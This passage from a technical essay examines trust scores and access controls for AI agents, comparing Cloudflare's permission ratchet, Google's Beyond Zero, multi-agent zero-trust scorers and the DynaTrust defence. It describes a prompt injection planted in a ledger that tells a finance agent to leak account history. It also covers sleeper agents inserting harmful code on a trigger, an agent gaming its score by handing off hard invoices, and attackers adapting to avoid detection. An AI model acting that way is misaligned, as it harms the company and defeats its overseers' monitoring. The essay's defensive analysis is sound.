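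The rule can cost very little. At the company's usual risk of 0.1 percent, with a $2 phone call that catches 80 percent of bad requests, the cost rule allows payments of up to $2,500 without a call. If a long clean record lowered the estimated risk to 0.01 percent, the cost rule would raise that limit to $25,000. Suppose the company keeps the limit at $2,500 and therefore calls about a $20,000 payment. If the lower estimate is right, the call raises the expected cost by 40 cents, from $2 to $2.40. If the risk is still 0.1 percent, the call lowers the expected cost by $14, from $20 to $6.

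But the rule offers little protection if the maximum is too high. If a company sets it at $50,000 to avoid having to approve exceptions, payments below that depend on the score. An agent with a good score can then make large payments, so the original objection still applies.

### Cloudflare's one-way ratchet

Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model* describes a stricter version of the rule from the network company Cloudflare. Each run of a task starts with a maximum set of permissions that nothing can expand. The system calculates this set by taking an approved template for the task and removing anything that the person or service starting the task isn't allowed to do. During the task, events named in advance, such as reading protected data, remove permissions. Silverlock calls this the *Trust Ratchet*, because permissions can only shrink. They return only when someone authorizes a new task.

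In Silverlock's example, a finance agent has ten minutes to fetch a report from a payment processor, compare it with two ledgers and post a summary to the finance team. The template also lets it open support cases with the processor. Because the report is protected, the system holds it back and removes the agent's access to the processor and its support desk. The system releases the report to the agent only after every enforcement point confirms the change.

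One ledger contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries to do so, but the software that handles its tool calls blocks the attempt. If the agent tries to connect to the support desk directly, the network blocks that too. It can't hide the data in its summary either, because the summary can contain only a status and some totals.

"Trust" here means what the task is still allowed to do. Silverlock explicitly separates it from any judgment of the agent's reliability, and nobody estimates the probability that the agent is compromised. In NIST's terms, the ratchet is contextual and criteria-based.

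Past runs can still lead to wider permissions, but only with a person's approval. The system reviews its logs and proposes removing permissions that many successful runs never used, or adding ones whose absence repeatedly causes legitimate work to fail. A policy owner decides, and any change applies only to later tasks. Silverlock warns that repeated refusals are weak evidence that a permission is needed, since an attacker can repeat a forbidden action until it looks routine.

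With the ratchet, a harmless event can remove a permission that the agent needs later in the same task. The restrictions also end with the task, so the next run can start with the full template even if someone hijacked the last one. A company could keep a risk score between runs and use it to lower the next run's starting permissions, but never to raise them above the template.

### Google's reasoning engine

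Google's approach puts more weight on judging each request. *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) presents it as the successor to BeyondCorp, the zero-trust model that Google introduced in 2014. BeyondCorp controls who may use an application, while Beyond Zero controls whether a person or agent may take a particular action on a particular piece of data.

Fixed policies set a baseline that every request must meet. An AI reasoning engine adds a further check based on the requester's job, current assignments and recent behaviour, and on the sensitivity of the data. It can allow the request, deny it or issue a challenge, such as requiring a manager's approval. Its decisions feed into later risk evaluations, including those for other applications.

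Running a language model before every action would be too slow, so the system must do much of this reasoning in advance. It works out facts such as which customers an employee is assigned to, then looks them up when a request arrives. A slower analysis searches for patterns, such as someone opening six times as many files as their peers, and can restrict access afterwards.

In Valente and Zalewski's example, an agent called SalesGenie is allowed to read sales reports, but it tries to open a highly confidential strategy document. BeyondCorp would allow the request because the agent and its user both have valid identities and machines. Beyond Zero detects that the user works only on regional sales accounts and has recently tried to reach other unrelated material. It requires the user to confirm the request and then get approval from the team that owns the document. When the user fails these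 challenges and a deeper analysis finds more evidence, the system restricts the user's access.

The user's higher risk score adds to the suspicion, but the challenges come from a fixed rule that anyone who opens highly confidential data must have a relevant work assignment. AI helps by working out who has which assignment and how sensitive the document is. The example therefore supports detailed rules backed by good data more than it supports a behavioural score.

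Beyond Zero doesn't clearly follow the rule that a score may only restrict. Valente and Zalewski describe permissions as a bubble that grows and shrinks with the work, which is compatible with the rule if the fixed policies limit the bubble's size. But they also foresee no longer requiring a security key touch when the same person appears at the same hour in the same place. That would be risky for agents, because an overnight accounts-payable agent runs at the same hour on the same machine every night, even after a prompt injection.

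The two designs handle each other's examples differently. Cloudflare's model would refuse SalesGenie because the document isn't in its task template, and an employee with a good reason to see it would have to start a new task. Beyond Zero would let that employee explain why they need it. In the finance example, the support desk is on the agent's original list of permissions, so Google's engine would have to detect that sending the account history there is abnormal. It might do so from the sensitivity of the data, but if it relied on the agent's apparent intent, the attacker could influence that too, as Silverlock points out.

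Silverlock considers the designs compatible, with the ratchet limiting what the reasoning engine has to judge. Combining them would satisfy the design rule if the engine couldn't waive checks that the template requires. Neither paper measures how well its design works, though Google says early internal prototypes and deployments have improved its detection of access abuse.

### Who scores the scorers?

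Roy, Praharaj and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-ZTA*, go further than Google and have language-model agents run the zero-trust components themselves. (The design is separate from Khan and Syed's similarly named Agent-ZTA.) A policy engine agent receives each request and consults "core" agents for identity, certificates and threats. If any core agent it consults says no, the system refuses the request. Otherwise the policy engine agent also consults supporting agents, which examine matters such as the machine's condition and the activity logs. Each agent $i$ returns a trust score $s_i$ and its confidence $c_i$, both between 0 and 1, and the system calculates

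$$T=\frac{\sum_i c_i s_i}{\sum_i c_i}$$

It allows the request if $T$ reaches the threshold for that part of the network, such as 0.85 for a sensitive area.

The result depends heavily on the confidence each agent reports, so a correct warning reported with low confidence has almost no effect. For example, three agents might give a trust score of 1 with confidences of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.70, while a supporting agent gives 0.2. If the supporting agent's confidence is 0.9, $T$ is 0.79 and the system refuses the request, but if it is 0.3, $T$ is 0.92 and the request goes through.

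Roy and colleagues tested the design on 160 synthetic requests in a simulated battlefield network. It decided 95 percent of them correctly, wrongly allowing three and wrongly refusing five. If-then rules written from the same policies got every request right. The rules took less than a millisecond, while the agents took between 46 and 134 seconds in the cases timed. Even at its fastest, the prototype handled about 0.6 requests a minute, so checking the accounts-payable agent's 180 tool calls for 60 invoices would take about five hours. Roy and colleagues ran it without graphics processors, and adding them would probably make it much faster.

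They argue that agents can assess new threats that no rule describes and can apply a changed policy without anyone rewriting code. The comparison doesn't test the first advantage, because the rules already covered every request.

The design is also meant to prevent any single compromised agent from granting access, but all the agents run on one copy of the same language model, so text that misleads one may mislead the rest. The policy engine agent also chooses which other agents to consult. In a test with a cloned certificate, the certificate agent approved the request and only the identity agent refused it, so the refusal depended on the policy engine agent consulting the identity agent. Roy and colleagues didn't test prompt injection, although request details and policy text go directly into the agents' prompts.

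In 2020, Rose and colleagues warned that an attacker might trick software that administers zero trust into granting access, or steal its credentials, which may be easier to misuse than a human administrator's. They also noted that an attacker could use stored monitoring data and access policies to identify which accounts are worth compromising.

It is better to end the chain of scorers with a simple program than with another agent, which could also be compromised. The program enforces the fixed maximum, and no scoring agent can change the program. Khan and Syed also keep the final decision in deterministic code outside the language model. With this design, a hijacked scorer could still halt legitimate work by reporting that every agent is dangerous. It could also hide a real compromise by reporting that every agent is safe, but the compromised agent would have only the permissions that zero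 trust gave it without a score.

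## When the loop misjudges ordinary agents

Even when nobody has tampered with the loop, it can halt legitimate work. The system may restrict a healthy agent because it behaves unusually for a day, makes two mistakes close together or takes on a new task. Most remedies slow the response to real attacks or give people more to do.

### A thousand false alarms for each real one

Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents and scores each one once a day. The system raises a false alarm for 0.1 percent of healthy agents and detects 90 percent of compromised ones. If one agent becomes compromised every 100 days, the company gets about 10 false alarms a day and one real alarm every 111 days, so fewer than one alarm in 1,000 is real.

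Almost all of the alarms are false because compromised agents are so rare, not because the detector is especially bad. If 0.1 percent of agents were compromised on any given day, as in the accounts-payable example, nearly half of its alarms would be real. Here the figure is one in a million. Even catching every compromised agent would raise the share of real alarms only from one in 1,100 to one in 1,000.

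Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about computer networks. He imagined a small site that produces a million log records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. If a detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on about one harmless record in 100,000, two thirds of its alarms are real. At one in 1,000, only 2 percent are, and Axelsson believed that staff would then learn to ignore them all. The conclusion holds wherever attacks are rare. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues that there is still no clear understanding of what a low false-alarm rate means.

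The number of false alarms per day also depends on what the system counts as one decision. If each of the 10,000 agents makes 180 tool calls a day and the system scores every call, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent produces 1,800 false alarms a day instead of 10.

Security teams already work under these conditions. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues measured the alerts at a real security operations centre. The centre received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, according to *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026). Only 0.01 percent were true attacks. Another 49 percent correctly matched a rule but had a legitimate business explanation, as an alert would if an accounts-payable agent opened the archive for an audit.

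Suspending agents automatically on alarms like these would cost far more than it saved. If suspending a healthy agent costs $2,000, as in the overnight example, the company would spend about $2.2 million on false alarms for each real compromise it caught, and each catch would prevent a theft of perhaps $40,000.

The company could wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* studies this middle course, called a waiting-time policy, because acting on every signal is costly and ignoring signals makes the detector useless. Suppose the company acts only when an agent sets off alarms on two consecutive days. If false alarms are independent from day to day, those that lead to action fall from 10 a day to one every 100 days, and nearly half of the double alarms are real. But the company now catches 81 percent of compromises instead of 90, and a hijacked agent making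 2 calls a second can make another 172,800 calls during the extra day. Waiting also helps much less if false alarms persist. If half of them recur the next day, for example because an audit lasts all week, the company still gets five false double alarms a day.

Sending every alarm to a person can also make that person worse at judging alarms when few are real. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes an earlier study in which people practised judging alarms and then took a test where 32 percent were real. People who had practised on a set with 12 percent real alarms caught fewer attacks in the test, and mistook more false alarms for attacks, than people whose practice set had 52 percent. Less than 0.1 percent of the alarms sent to a reviewer of the 10,000 agents would be real.

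Analysts often silence a noisy rule by adding an exception. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran traced nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. Maintainers added exceptions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An estimated 86.7 percent of exceptions were still in force three years later, and they lasted just as long when the rule was the only one in the collection covering a given type of attack. Adding an exception solves an immediate problem, but nobody has the job of removing it later.

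These figures come from shared rules, so they don't show what companies do with their own exceptions. But an administrator who marks an agent's archive access as safe makes a similar decision, and she could set it to expire each year. The alarm would then come back, and someone would have to check whether the reason for the exception still applied.

### When a restriction lowers the score

A restricted agent gets more refusals. If the system counts those refusals as failures, the restriction pushes down the score that caused it.

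Suppose an agent succeeds 98 percent of the time and the system counts each failure three times. Its trust settles at 0.94 under the steady-state formula. If an agent's trust falls below 0.8, the company withdraws its access to part of the supplier register. Once restricted, the agent works as well as before, but the gateway refuses about 29 percent of its requests. These refusals lower its recorded success rate to 70 percent, and its trust settles at 0.44.

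The initial dip can happen by chance. With a forgetting factor of 0.95, two failures in a row lower the agent's trust from 0.94 to 0.72. An agent that processes 60 invoices a day with a 2 percent failure rate will have two failures in a row about once every 42 working days. Once its trust has settled at 0.44, it would need 27 straight successes to get back above 0.8. With so many refusals, the chance of that on any one attempt is about 1 in 15,000. A healthy agent therefore has two stable trust levels, and a short run of failures can move it from the higher to the lower, where it will probably stay.

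Existing systems do count refusals. Microsoft's failed-access detection is one, and its description doesn't distinguish between permissions the agent never had and those the company has just withdrawn.

*KYA* (Quadri, 2026) describes an open-source system that scores people, agents and automated services on one scale. Each starts with a trust score of 50 out of 100. A refused tool call lowers the score by 2 points, and an attempt to use a tool outside the agent's list lowers it by 3. A score below 40 counts as "risky" and one below 15 as "blocked". If an administrator removes a permission by mistake and the agent keeps retrying twice a second, 18 refusals take its score from 50 to 14, within the "blocked" range, in nine seconds. Scores recover with time, but far too slowly to prevent this.

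A healthy agent can also lose points for another agent's mistakes. KYA counts a subagent's violations against the agent that delegated the work, so that an attacker can't hide behind a subagent. If an intake agent hands invoices to a misconfigured payment agent, twelve attempts by the payment agent to use a tool outside its list would take the intake agent from a score of 50 to "blocked".

Quadri limits the damage by keeping a separate misbehaviour score out of real-time decisions. The gates that allow or refuse actions report violations to this score but don't read it, so an agent's past refusals can't lead to new ones through the score. The score also grows with the logarithm of the number of events of each type, so fifteen refusals count four times as much as one. However, a high misbehaviour score doesn't stop a hijacked agent until a person responds.

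A company that wants an automatic response can exclude refusals caused by its own restriction from the agent's success rate. The rate on requests the agent may still make is then 98 percent, and its trust returns to 0.94. But if the agent has been hijacked, the company would be ignoring its repeated attempts to regain the permissions it lost. The company should therefore keep counting attempts to use permissions the agent never had.

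Probation provides better evidence because it shows how the agent performs with its normal permissions. The company could let the agent handle 20 ordinary invoices while a clerk checks each payment before it goes out. At $2 a check, this costs $40.

### Oscillation around a threshold

Even when the system lets an agent recover, it may restrict the agent again almost immediately. Suppose the company restricts agents when their trust score falls below 0.9 and lifts the restriction at the same score. One failure takes an agent from 0.94 to 0.82, and 13 successes bring it back above 0.9. An agent that fails once in 50 invoices would be restricted and released about once a day. Each change can interrupt a task, and clerks soon stop treating a restriction as a sign of trouble.

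Separate thresholds for tightening and relaxing prevent most of these changes, much as a thermostat turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21. If the company restricts an agent below 0.7 and releases it above 0.9, one failure or even two in a row no longer triggers a restriction. Three in a row lower trust to 0.64, and the agent then needs 30 successes, or half a day's work, to get its permissions back.

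The gap between the thresholds delays both restriction and release. A faulty agent can make three bad payments before the company restricts it, where the single threshold allowed one. A healthy agent that has an unlucky run stays restricted for 30 invoices, compared with five if the company released it at 0.7. A wide gap also makes a lockout worse. If refusals count as failures and hold trust near 0.44, the agent is even further from a release threshold of 0.9 than from one of 0.8.

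Slow feedback causes another kind of oscillation. Suppose the system halves an agent's payment limit every hour while its risk score stays high, but the score takes a day to reflect a change in behaviour. After eight hours the limit has fallen from $10,000 to $39, although the first cut may have been enough. When the score drops, a rule that doubles the limit every hour will overshoot in the other direction. The company can instead make one change and wait long enough for the score to reflect it, but if that change was too mild, the agent will do more damage during the wait.

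### When the baseline no longer fits

A company may give an agent a new task and leave its old baseline in place. In the Bayesian example, healthy agents opened an unfamiliar folder on 2 percent of days, and the event multiplied the odds of compromise by 20. If the accounts-payable agent starts handling refunds, and healthy agents doing that work open unfamiliar folders on 20 percent of days, the correct multiplier falls to 2. A healthy agent will now set off the signal ten times as often, and if the system still uses 20, each signal will leave the odds of compromise ten times too high.

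Quadri detects changes in an agent's definition with a cryptographic fingerprint of 18 fields, including its instructions, tools, model and level of access. Changing a single character changes the fingerprint and triggers human review of the new definition. KYA also compares how an agent is supposed to run with how it actually runs. If its settings call for human involvement but it works alone 90 percent of the time, the system reports the mismatch.

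The fingerprint can prompt the company to build a new baseline, but it treats a corrected spelling mistake in the instructions like a new tool. It also misses changes outside the definition. A model provider may alter a model without changing its name, a tool may start returning different data, or the documents an agent searches may change. Quadri lists all three as limits of the detector.

A shared change can affect the whole fleet at once. If the provider updates the model behind all 10,000 agents overnight and 5 percent of them then behave unusually, the company gets 500 alarms. Treating each alarm as evidence against one agent would halt much of the company's work. When many agents with the same model set off alarms on the same morning, the company should suspect that the baseline is out of date and pause automatic restrictions while someone investigates. The pause is dangerous if the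 common cause is an attack, such as a malicious update to a tool all the agents use, so fixed limits on payments and data should stay in force.

### Refused actions have no outcome

The system's mistakes can be corrected only if someone discovers them. If it allows a fraudulent payment, the supplier eventually complains. The company can also count the payments the system refuses, but it can't tell how many were false alarms, because nobody learns whether a refused payment would have been harmless.

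Training on the recorded outcomes makes this worse. The record includes bad payments that the system allowed but not good payments that it refused, so it can reveal when a rule is too loose but not when it is too strict. If the system also stores every refusal as a confirmed attack, its past refusals will count as evidence that refusing was correct.

Reviewing refused payments can supply the missing outcomes. Suppose the system refuses 100 payments a month, and a clerk phones the suppliers behind 20 of them, chosen at random. If 19 are genuine, the best estimate is that 95 percent of the refusals were mistakes, although with so few calls the true figure could plausibly be as low as 75 percent. If 190 out of 200 are genuine, the plausible range narrows to about 91 to 98 percent. The sample must be random because payments that suppliers complain about are more likely to be genuine than the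 rest.

For low-stakes, reversible actions, the company can allow a random few of the requests it would otherwise refuse, perhaps one in twenty directory lookups, and see what happens. It shouldn't do this with a $50,000 payment, where the phone call gives much the same information at far less risk.

Missed attacks are harder to measure by sampling. If the company inspects 10 of its 10,000 agents at random each day, and one agent is compromised every 100 days, it would find a newly compromised agent about once every 270 years. It has to stage attacks to estimate its detection rate, and the estimate will apply only to attacks like the staged ones.

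### Testing calibration

A risk score is *calibrated* if events happen as often as it predicts. To test this, the company groups payments by score and compares the predicted number of bad payments in each group with the number it found. Here is an invented example with 6,000 payments whose true outcomes the company knows.

| Score range | Payments | Average score | Bad payments predicted | Bad payments found |
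|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 5,000 | 0.2% | 10 | 9 |
| 1–5% | 800 | 2.5% | 20 | 8 |
| 5–20% | 150 | 10% | 15 | 5 |
| Above 20% | 50 | 40% | 20 | 7 |

The lowest scores are about right, but the others are roughly three times too high. Under the cost rule, the company refuses a $50,000 payment if the probability that it is bad is above 4.7 percent. The average score in the 5–20 percent group is above that limit, so the company would refuse the payment. But only 3.3 percent of the payments in that group were bad, and at that rate the rule requires a phone call instead. The company can correct the scores by replacing each group's average score with the observed rate of bad payments.

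But that group had only five bad payments, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 8 percent, and the company can't be sure that refusal is wrong. It also needs outcomes for payments it would normally refuse. If it checked all the low-scoring payments in a group but only a tenth of the high-scoring ones, it must count each checked high-scoring payment ten times.

A well-calibrated score isn't necessarily useful. A system that gives every agent the fleet's average risk is perfectly calibrated, but it can't distinguish a hijacked agent from a healthy one. Calibration is also slow to test when compromises are rare. If a fleet of 10,000 agents has one compromise every 100 days, a year provides only three or four cases, far too few to fill a table like this one.

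### ToolChain-CRC

*Conformal risk control* is a statistical method that chooses a threshold without requiring calibrated scores. It uses how thresholds would have performed on past cases with known outcomes to choose one that limits the expected harm on the next case. *ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) applies the method to agents that search for documents and use tools.

They judge a whole run, from the user's request to the final answer, because an answer can look sound even when the agent retrieved the wrong document. Each step gets a risk score $S_j$ between 0 and 1, and the score for the run is

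$$S=1-\prod_j(1-S_j)$$

Three steps with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05 give a run score of 0.32. Long runs score high even if every step looks safe. The accounts-payable agent makes three calls to pay one invoice, so a run that covers a night's 60 invoices has 180 calls. If each call scores 0.01, the run scores 0.84. A company would have to keep its runs similar in length or combine the scores differently. Opoku and Banahene also offer a weighted average.

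To choose a threshold $\lambda$, the system takes $n$ past runs that someone has audited. Let $Y_i$ be 1 if run $i$ failed the audit and 0 if it passed, and let $A_i(\lambda)$ be 1 if the run's score is at or below the threshold, so that the system would have accepted it. The system picks the highest threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{1+\sum_{i=1}^{n}Y_iA_i(\lambda)}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the risk the company is willing to accept. With 999 past runs and a target of 8 percent, the threshold may let through at most 79 failed runs. The probability that the system accepts the next run and that the run fails is then at most 8 percent, apart from a small error that comes from testing a limited number of thresholds. Above the threshold, the agent can search again, use a safer tool, give up or ask a person.

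The method allows steps within a run to depend on each other, so it avoids the independence assumption that inflated the Bayesian risk score in the audit example. But it requires whole runs to be *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling past and future runs would make no statistical difference. A new model or task breaks this condition.

To handle changing conditions, ToolChain-CRC gives more weight to past runs that resemble the current ones. It also reports an *effective sample size*, which shows how many past runs support the decision after weighting. Suppose 900 of 1,000 past runs are routine and 100 are audits. If a new audit is judged by weighting the past audits equally and giving the routine runs no weight, the effective sample size is 100.

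The guarantee then becomes approximate, and the risk can exceed the target by a margin that depends on how far conditions have moved and how strongly failures depend on that movement. The company has to estimate both from features that may not capture what has changed. In one of Opoku and Banahene's tests, the estimated margin was 0.675, more than eight times the target risk of 0.08, so the bound revealed very little about the actual risk. They present the margin as a warning that the old data no longer fits.

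The most realistic test ran a search-and-tool loop on public text passages, then made the tasks harder. The method kept the risk at 0.055, below the target of 0.08, while a threshold based only on the final answer allowed 0.355. Scoring the whole run without adjusting for the harder tasks gave 0.229, so the adjustment mattered here, though it added little in some of the other tests.

The result looks much weaker from the user's side. The system intervened in 86.4 percent of the harder tasks and accepted only 13.6 percent. Since accepted failures made up 5.5 percent of all tasks, about 40 percent of the accepted tasks failed. The guarantee limits how often a task is both accepted and faulty, not the failure rate among accepted tasks, so a system that accepted nothing would satisfy it. Opoku and Banahene recognise that stopping everything would be useless and recommend reporting the intervention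 rate alongside the risk.

The test was deliberately severe. Retrieval failed in 91.4 percent of the harder tasks, so a high intervention rate was reasonable. Because the test used simple fixed tools and no language model, its results are weak evidence of how often a working agent would be interrupted.

Missing outcomes limit this method too. To learn whether a higher threshold would be safe, the company needs to audit runs that score above the current one. If it stops those runs and never reviews them, it can lower the threshold as failures appear but has no evidence for raising it.

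### Can repeated tightening make agents useless?

KYA makes this one-way movement a safety rule. It has default weights for risk factors such as handling personal data or being able to run code. A company can raise those weights but can't set them below the defaults. After a serious incident, the software finds the factors that contributed to the agent's score and proposes higher weights, which take effect only if an operator approves them.

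The same limit applies to recommendations from outside the company. KYA checks the sender's signature, the expiry date and whether the new weight respects the limit, then waits for approval. A company can have selected changes approved automatically, but they still have to pass the other checks. An attacker who stole the sender's signing key could therefore tighten restrictions on agents but couldn't push weights below the defaults.

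Quadri forbids fully automatic changes because a false alarm might silently weaken the controls. Given the limit, though, a false alarm is more likely to tighten them. The approval step also helps in that case, since an operator can reject a proposal based on an incident that turned out to be harmless.

Repeated approvals can still move an agent into a higher risk range. In one of Quadri's examples, a bank's sanctions-screening agent scores 34 out of 100, and an approved recommendation raises its score to 38. If each later approved recommendation also added four points, the agent would move from medium to high risk after seven of them and reach the critical range, which requires explicit approval, after thirteen. At one a month, the agent would reach the critical range in just over a year, even if its behaviour never changed.

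The description doesn't make clear whether a company can lower a weight after raising it. The software rejects any weight below the default, so a company that had raised a weight from 12 to 30 could apparently lower it to 20. But according to the accompanying mathematical result, a company's weights never decrease. If that applies to every update, a mistaken increase is permanent. The platform's administrators can lower the defaults, but that doesn't lower a weight the company has already raised.

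I think repeated tightening will eventually make agents useless unless the company also has a way to reverse it. The controls change in response to the problems people notice, so incidents lead to proposals to tighten them, while refusals of harmless work lead to no proposals. The same tendency moved SigmaHQ's rules in the opposite direction, towards more exceptions, because noise gave people a reason to loosen them and little prompted anyone to tighten them again.

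One solution is to give each increase in a weight an expiry date. After 90 days, the weight would return to its earlier value unless an operator renewed the increase based on recent incidents and a random sample of refused actions. This takes regular work, and a careless operator might let a necessary control lapse, though the platform's defaults would still set a minimum.

Quadri acknowledges that the weights come from expert judgment and that nobody has calibrated them against real incidents. KYA blocked or flagged 89 percent of 1,200 attack probes, but that figure doesn't show how often it would interfere with ordinary work. A company would need to measure that interference before deciding whether another increase was worthwhile.

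### Conditions under which a loop adapts well

The accounts-payable agent handles 60 invoices a day and the company can check most of them, so there is plenty of evidence about its reliability but almost none about compromise, which may never happen to it. A loop can therefore learn how often an agent makes mistakes much more easily than it can learn to recognise a theft. Fixed limits are more dependable against theft.

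| Condition | The loop adapts well | The loop adapts badly | A safer response when the condition fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent outcomes | The agent pays 60 invoices a day | The agent negotiates one contract a month | Use fixed limits and a person's approval |
| Independent outcomes | Mistakes on different invoices have different causes | One outage leads to six duplicate payments | Count the outage as one event |
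| Stable tasks | The agent handles the same kind of invoice all year | Its tools and duties change every week | Review each version and pause learning after a change |
| Quick feedback | The bank rejects an incorrect account within minutes | A supplier complains three weeks later | Check a random sample before payment |
| Reversible restrictions | The company restores a payment limit the next morning | A refused order loses a customer | Ask for a check before refusing |

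## When agents or attackers adapt to the score

The earlier calculations used fixed likelihood ratios, which assumes that attackers behave the same way whether or not they are being scored. In the Bayesian example, opening an unfamiliar folder multiplied the odds of compromise by 20. If attackers learn that the folder affects the score and open it no more often than healthy agents do, the ratio falls to 1. The system will also keep lowering the odds by 39 percent after every quiet day, even though a quiet day is no longer evidence either way.

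*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) assumes that the adversary knows the rules of the system, a convention from cryptography called Kerckhoffs' principle. A company should assume the same about its risk score. The most reliable signals are those an attacker can't avoid without giving up his goal. For example, a thief can't profit from the accounts-payable agent unless money reaches an account he can use, so checking who owns the account remains useful even if he knows about the check.

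Agents can also adapt without an attacker. Suppose the company rewards its agents for high trust scores, and the accounts-payable agent gets 98 percent of routine invoices right but only 80 percent of difficult ones, which make up a tenth of its work. Its overall success rate is 96.2 percent. If it learns to hand every difficult invoice to a clerk, its rate rises to 98 percent, although it is no more reliable and the clerk has more work. Scoring each type of invoice separately and counting the handovers would reveal the change.

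### Good conduct before misuse

A *sleeper agent* behaves well until a particular trigger makes it misbehave. Its good record can be accurate and still be a poor guide to what it will do next, because none of its past work included the trigger.

*DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence for groups of cooperating agents. A small language model first screens each instruction that one agent sends another. If the instruction isn't clearly harmless, a jury of trusted agents with relevant roles votes on it, with each vote weighted by the juror's trust score times its stated confidence. The outcome then updates the sender's trust, which is a Beta score. A safe result adds $v$ to the count of successes and an unsafe one adds $v\Psi$ to the count of failures, where $v$ is larger for critical tasks and the penalty factor $\Psi$ is much greater than 1. When an agent's trust falls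 below 0.3, the system disconnects it and starts a replacement with the same role and an empty memory.

Li and colleagues tested this on programming tasks, using four frameworks for building groups of agents and five language models. They included five ordinary tasks for every attack trigger. Some of the programming agents worked normally until a trigger appeared, then inserted harmful instructions or code. The table compares DynaTrust with no defence and with a zero-tolerance rule that isolates an agent immediately. The share of attacks blocked excludes those the underlying model refused by itself.

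| Defence | Attacks blocked | Harmless tasks completed | Harmless tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 85.4% | – |
| Zero tolerance | 94.8% | 66.5% | 15.3% |
| DynaTrust | 92.4% | 84.9% | 2.2% |

An earlier defence called AgentShield, which judges each interaction separately, blocked 48.7 percent. (The abstract puts DynaTrust's improvement over AgentShield at 41.7 percent, which doesn't match these averages, and one of the 20 combinations of framework and model fell just below the claimed minimum of 86 percent.)

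Without its trust history, DynaTrust blocked about 80 percent of attacks on average and flagged about 7 percent of harmless tasks. Remembering past conduct improved both figures, but the screening and the jury did most of the blocking.

About one task in six in DynaTrust's test was an attack. If only one in 1,000 were, about 4 percent of the alarms would be real because of the base-rate problem. The triggers were also fixed in advance, so the results don't show how DynaTrust would do against an attacker who had studied it.

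In a longer run of 100 turns, a sleeper agent mixed attacks with ordinary work. Its trust score dropped at turns 7 and 34, partly recovered each time, and fell below 0.3 only at turn 69. The jury can block individual instructions in the meantime, but 69 turns is a long time to rely on the jury alone for an agent that makes payments.

The published update has no forgetting factor, so a long good record makes the response even slower. Adding one would speed up the response, but the agent's violations would also stop counting against it quickly. A company can avoid this by making good conduct fade from the score faster than bad conduct.

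### The Trust-Vulnerability Paradox

Even accurate trust can cause harm if it makes agents less careful. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, call this the *Trust-Vulnerability Paradox*, because trust that helps agents work together also exposes more information. They ran 1,488 exchanges across 19 invented scenarios. In each, an agent holding sensitive information received a request from another agent. For instance, a project manager preparing a budget needs the total payroll but not individual salaries.

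The experimenters set one agent's trust in another at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 and measured how often the first agent revealed sensitive information that the task didn't require. These are the results with one framework, AgentScope.

| Model | Trust 0.1 | Trust 0.5 | Trust 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5% | 22% | 71% |

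Low trust didn't guarantee discretion. With a different framework, AutoGen, DeepSeek revealed too much in 38 percent of exchanges even at the lowest level.

Xu and colleagues also tested two defences. One splits a secret among several agents, so that no single agent can reveal it. The other adds a guardian agent that checks each reply before it goes out. At high trust, splitting secrets reduced Llama-3-8B's rate from 71 to 38 percent, and the guardian reduced it to 36 percent. At low trust, both defences raised the rate slightly. Xu and colleagues attribute the increase from secret-splitting to the extra messages, which their strict measure counts as slight exposure.

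The experiment tests what happens when a model is told to trust another agent, which isn't the same as an agent earning trust over time. The evidence for the benefit of trust is also weak. Xu and colleagues report that task success rose with trust, but their success rates match their exposure rates, including 71 percent for Llama-3-8B at high trust. The rise in exposure is better supported and is a good reason not to let an agent's reputation determine what others tell it.

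### Holding the score close to its weakest part

Trust-Gated Capability Control, the design by Nipu and colleagues that uses forgetting and failure penalties, is meant to resolve the paradox. It keeps a separate Beta score for each of five dimensions of trust:

- epistemic: whether the agent's claims are reliable
- behavioural: whether it cooperates
- role: whether it keeps to its assigned job
- social: whether it is accountable to others
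- institutional: whether it follows the organisation's rules

Failure in one dimension can lower trust in those that depend on it. If $T_\ell$ is the score for dimension $\ell$ and $C_{\ell k}$, between 0 and 1, is how strongly it depends on an earlier dimension $k$, the adjusted score is

$$\tilde T_\ell=T_\ell\prod_{k<\ell}\bigl(1-C_{\ell k}(1-T_k)\bigr)$$

Suppose the accounts-payable agent cooperates well but keeps giving the wrong account numbers, so its behavioural trust is 0.9 and its epistemic trust is 0.3. With a dependence of 0.5, its adjusted behavioural trust is 0.9 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.585.

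The system then combines the five adjusted scores with a power mean:

$$\Phi=\Bigl(\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell\,\tilde T_\ell^{\,p}\Bigr)^{1/p},\qquad p<0$$

The weights $\alpha_\ell$ add up to 1. A more negative $p$ brings the result closer to the lowest score. With equal weights and $p=-6$, four adjusted scores of 0.9 and one of 0.3 combine to 0.39, compared with an ordinary average of 0.78.

An agent receives a capability, such as permission to request payments, only if $\Phi$ reaches that capability's threshold and each dimension the capability requires reaches its own minimum. The system repeats the test at every step and revokes the capability if the agent fails.

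The second condition is useful because the weights can change. The system increases the weight of whichever dimension has recently caused the most harm, which reduces the weights of the others. If the weight of epistemic trust, the failing dimension in the example, fell to 0.01 and the other dimensions shared the rest equally, the combined score would be 0.63. A separate minimum for epistemic trust would still stop the agent.

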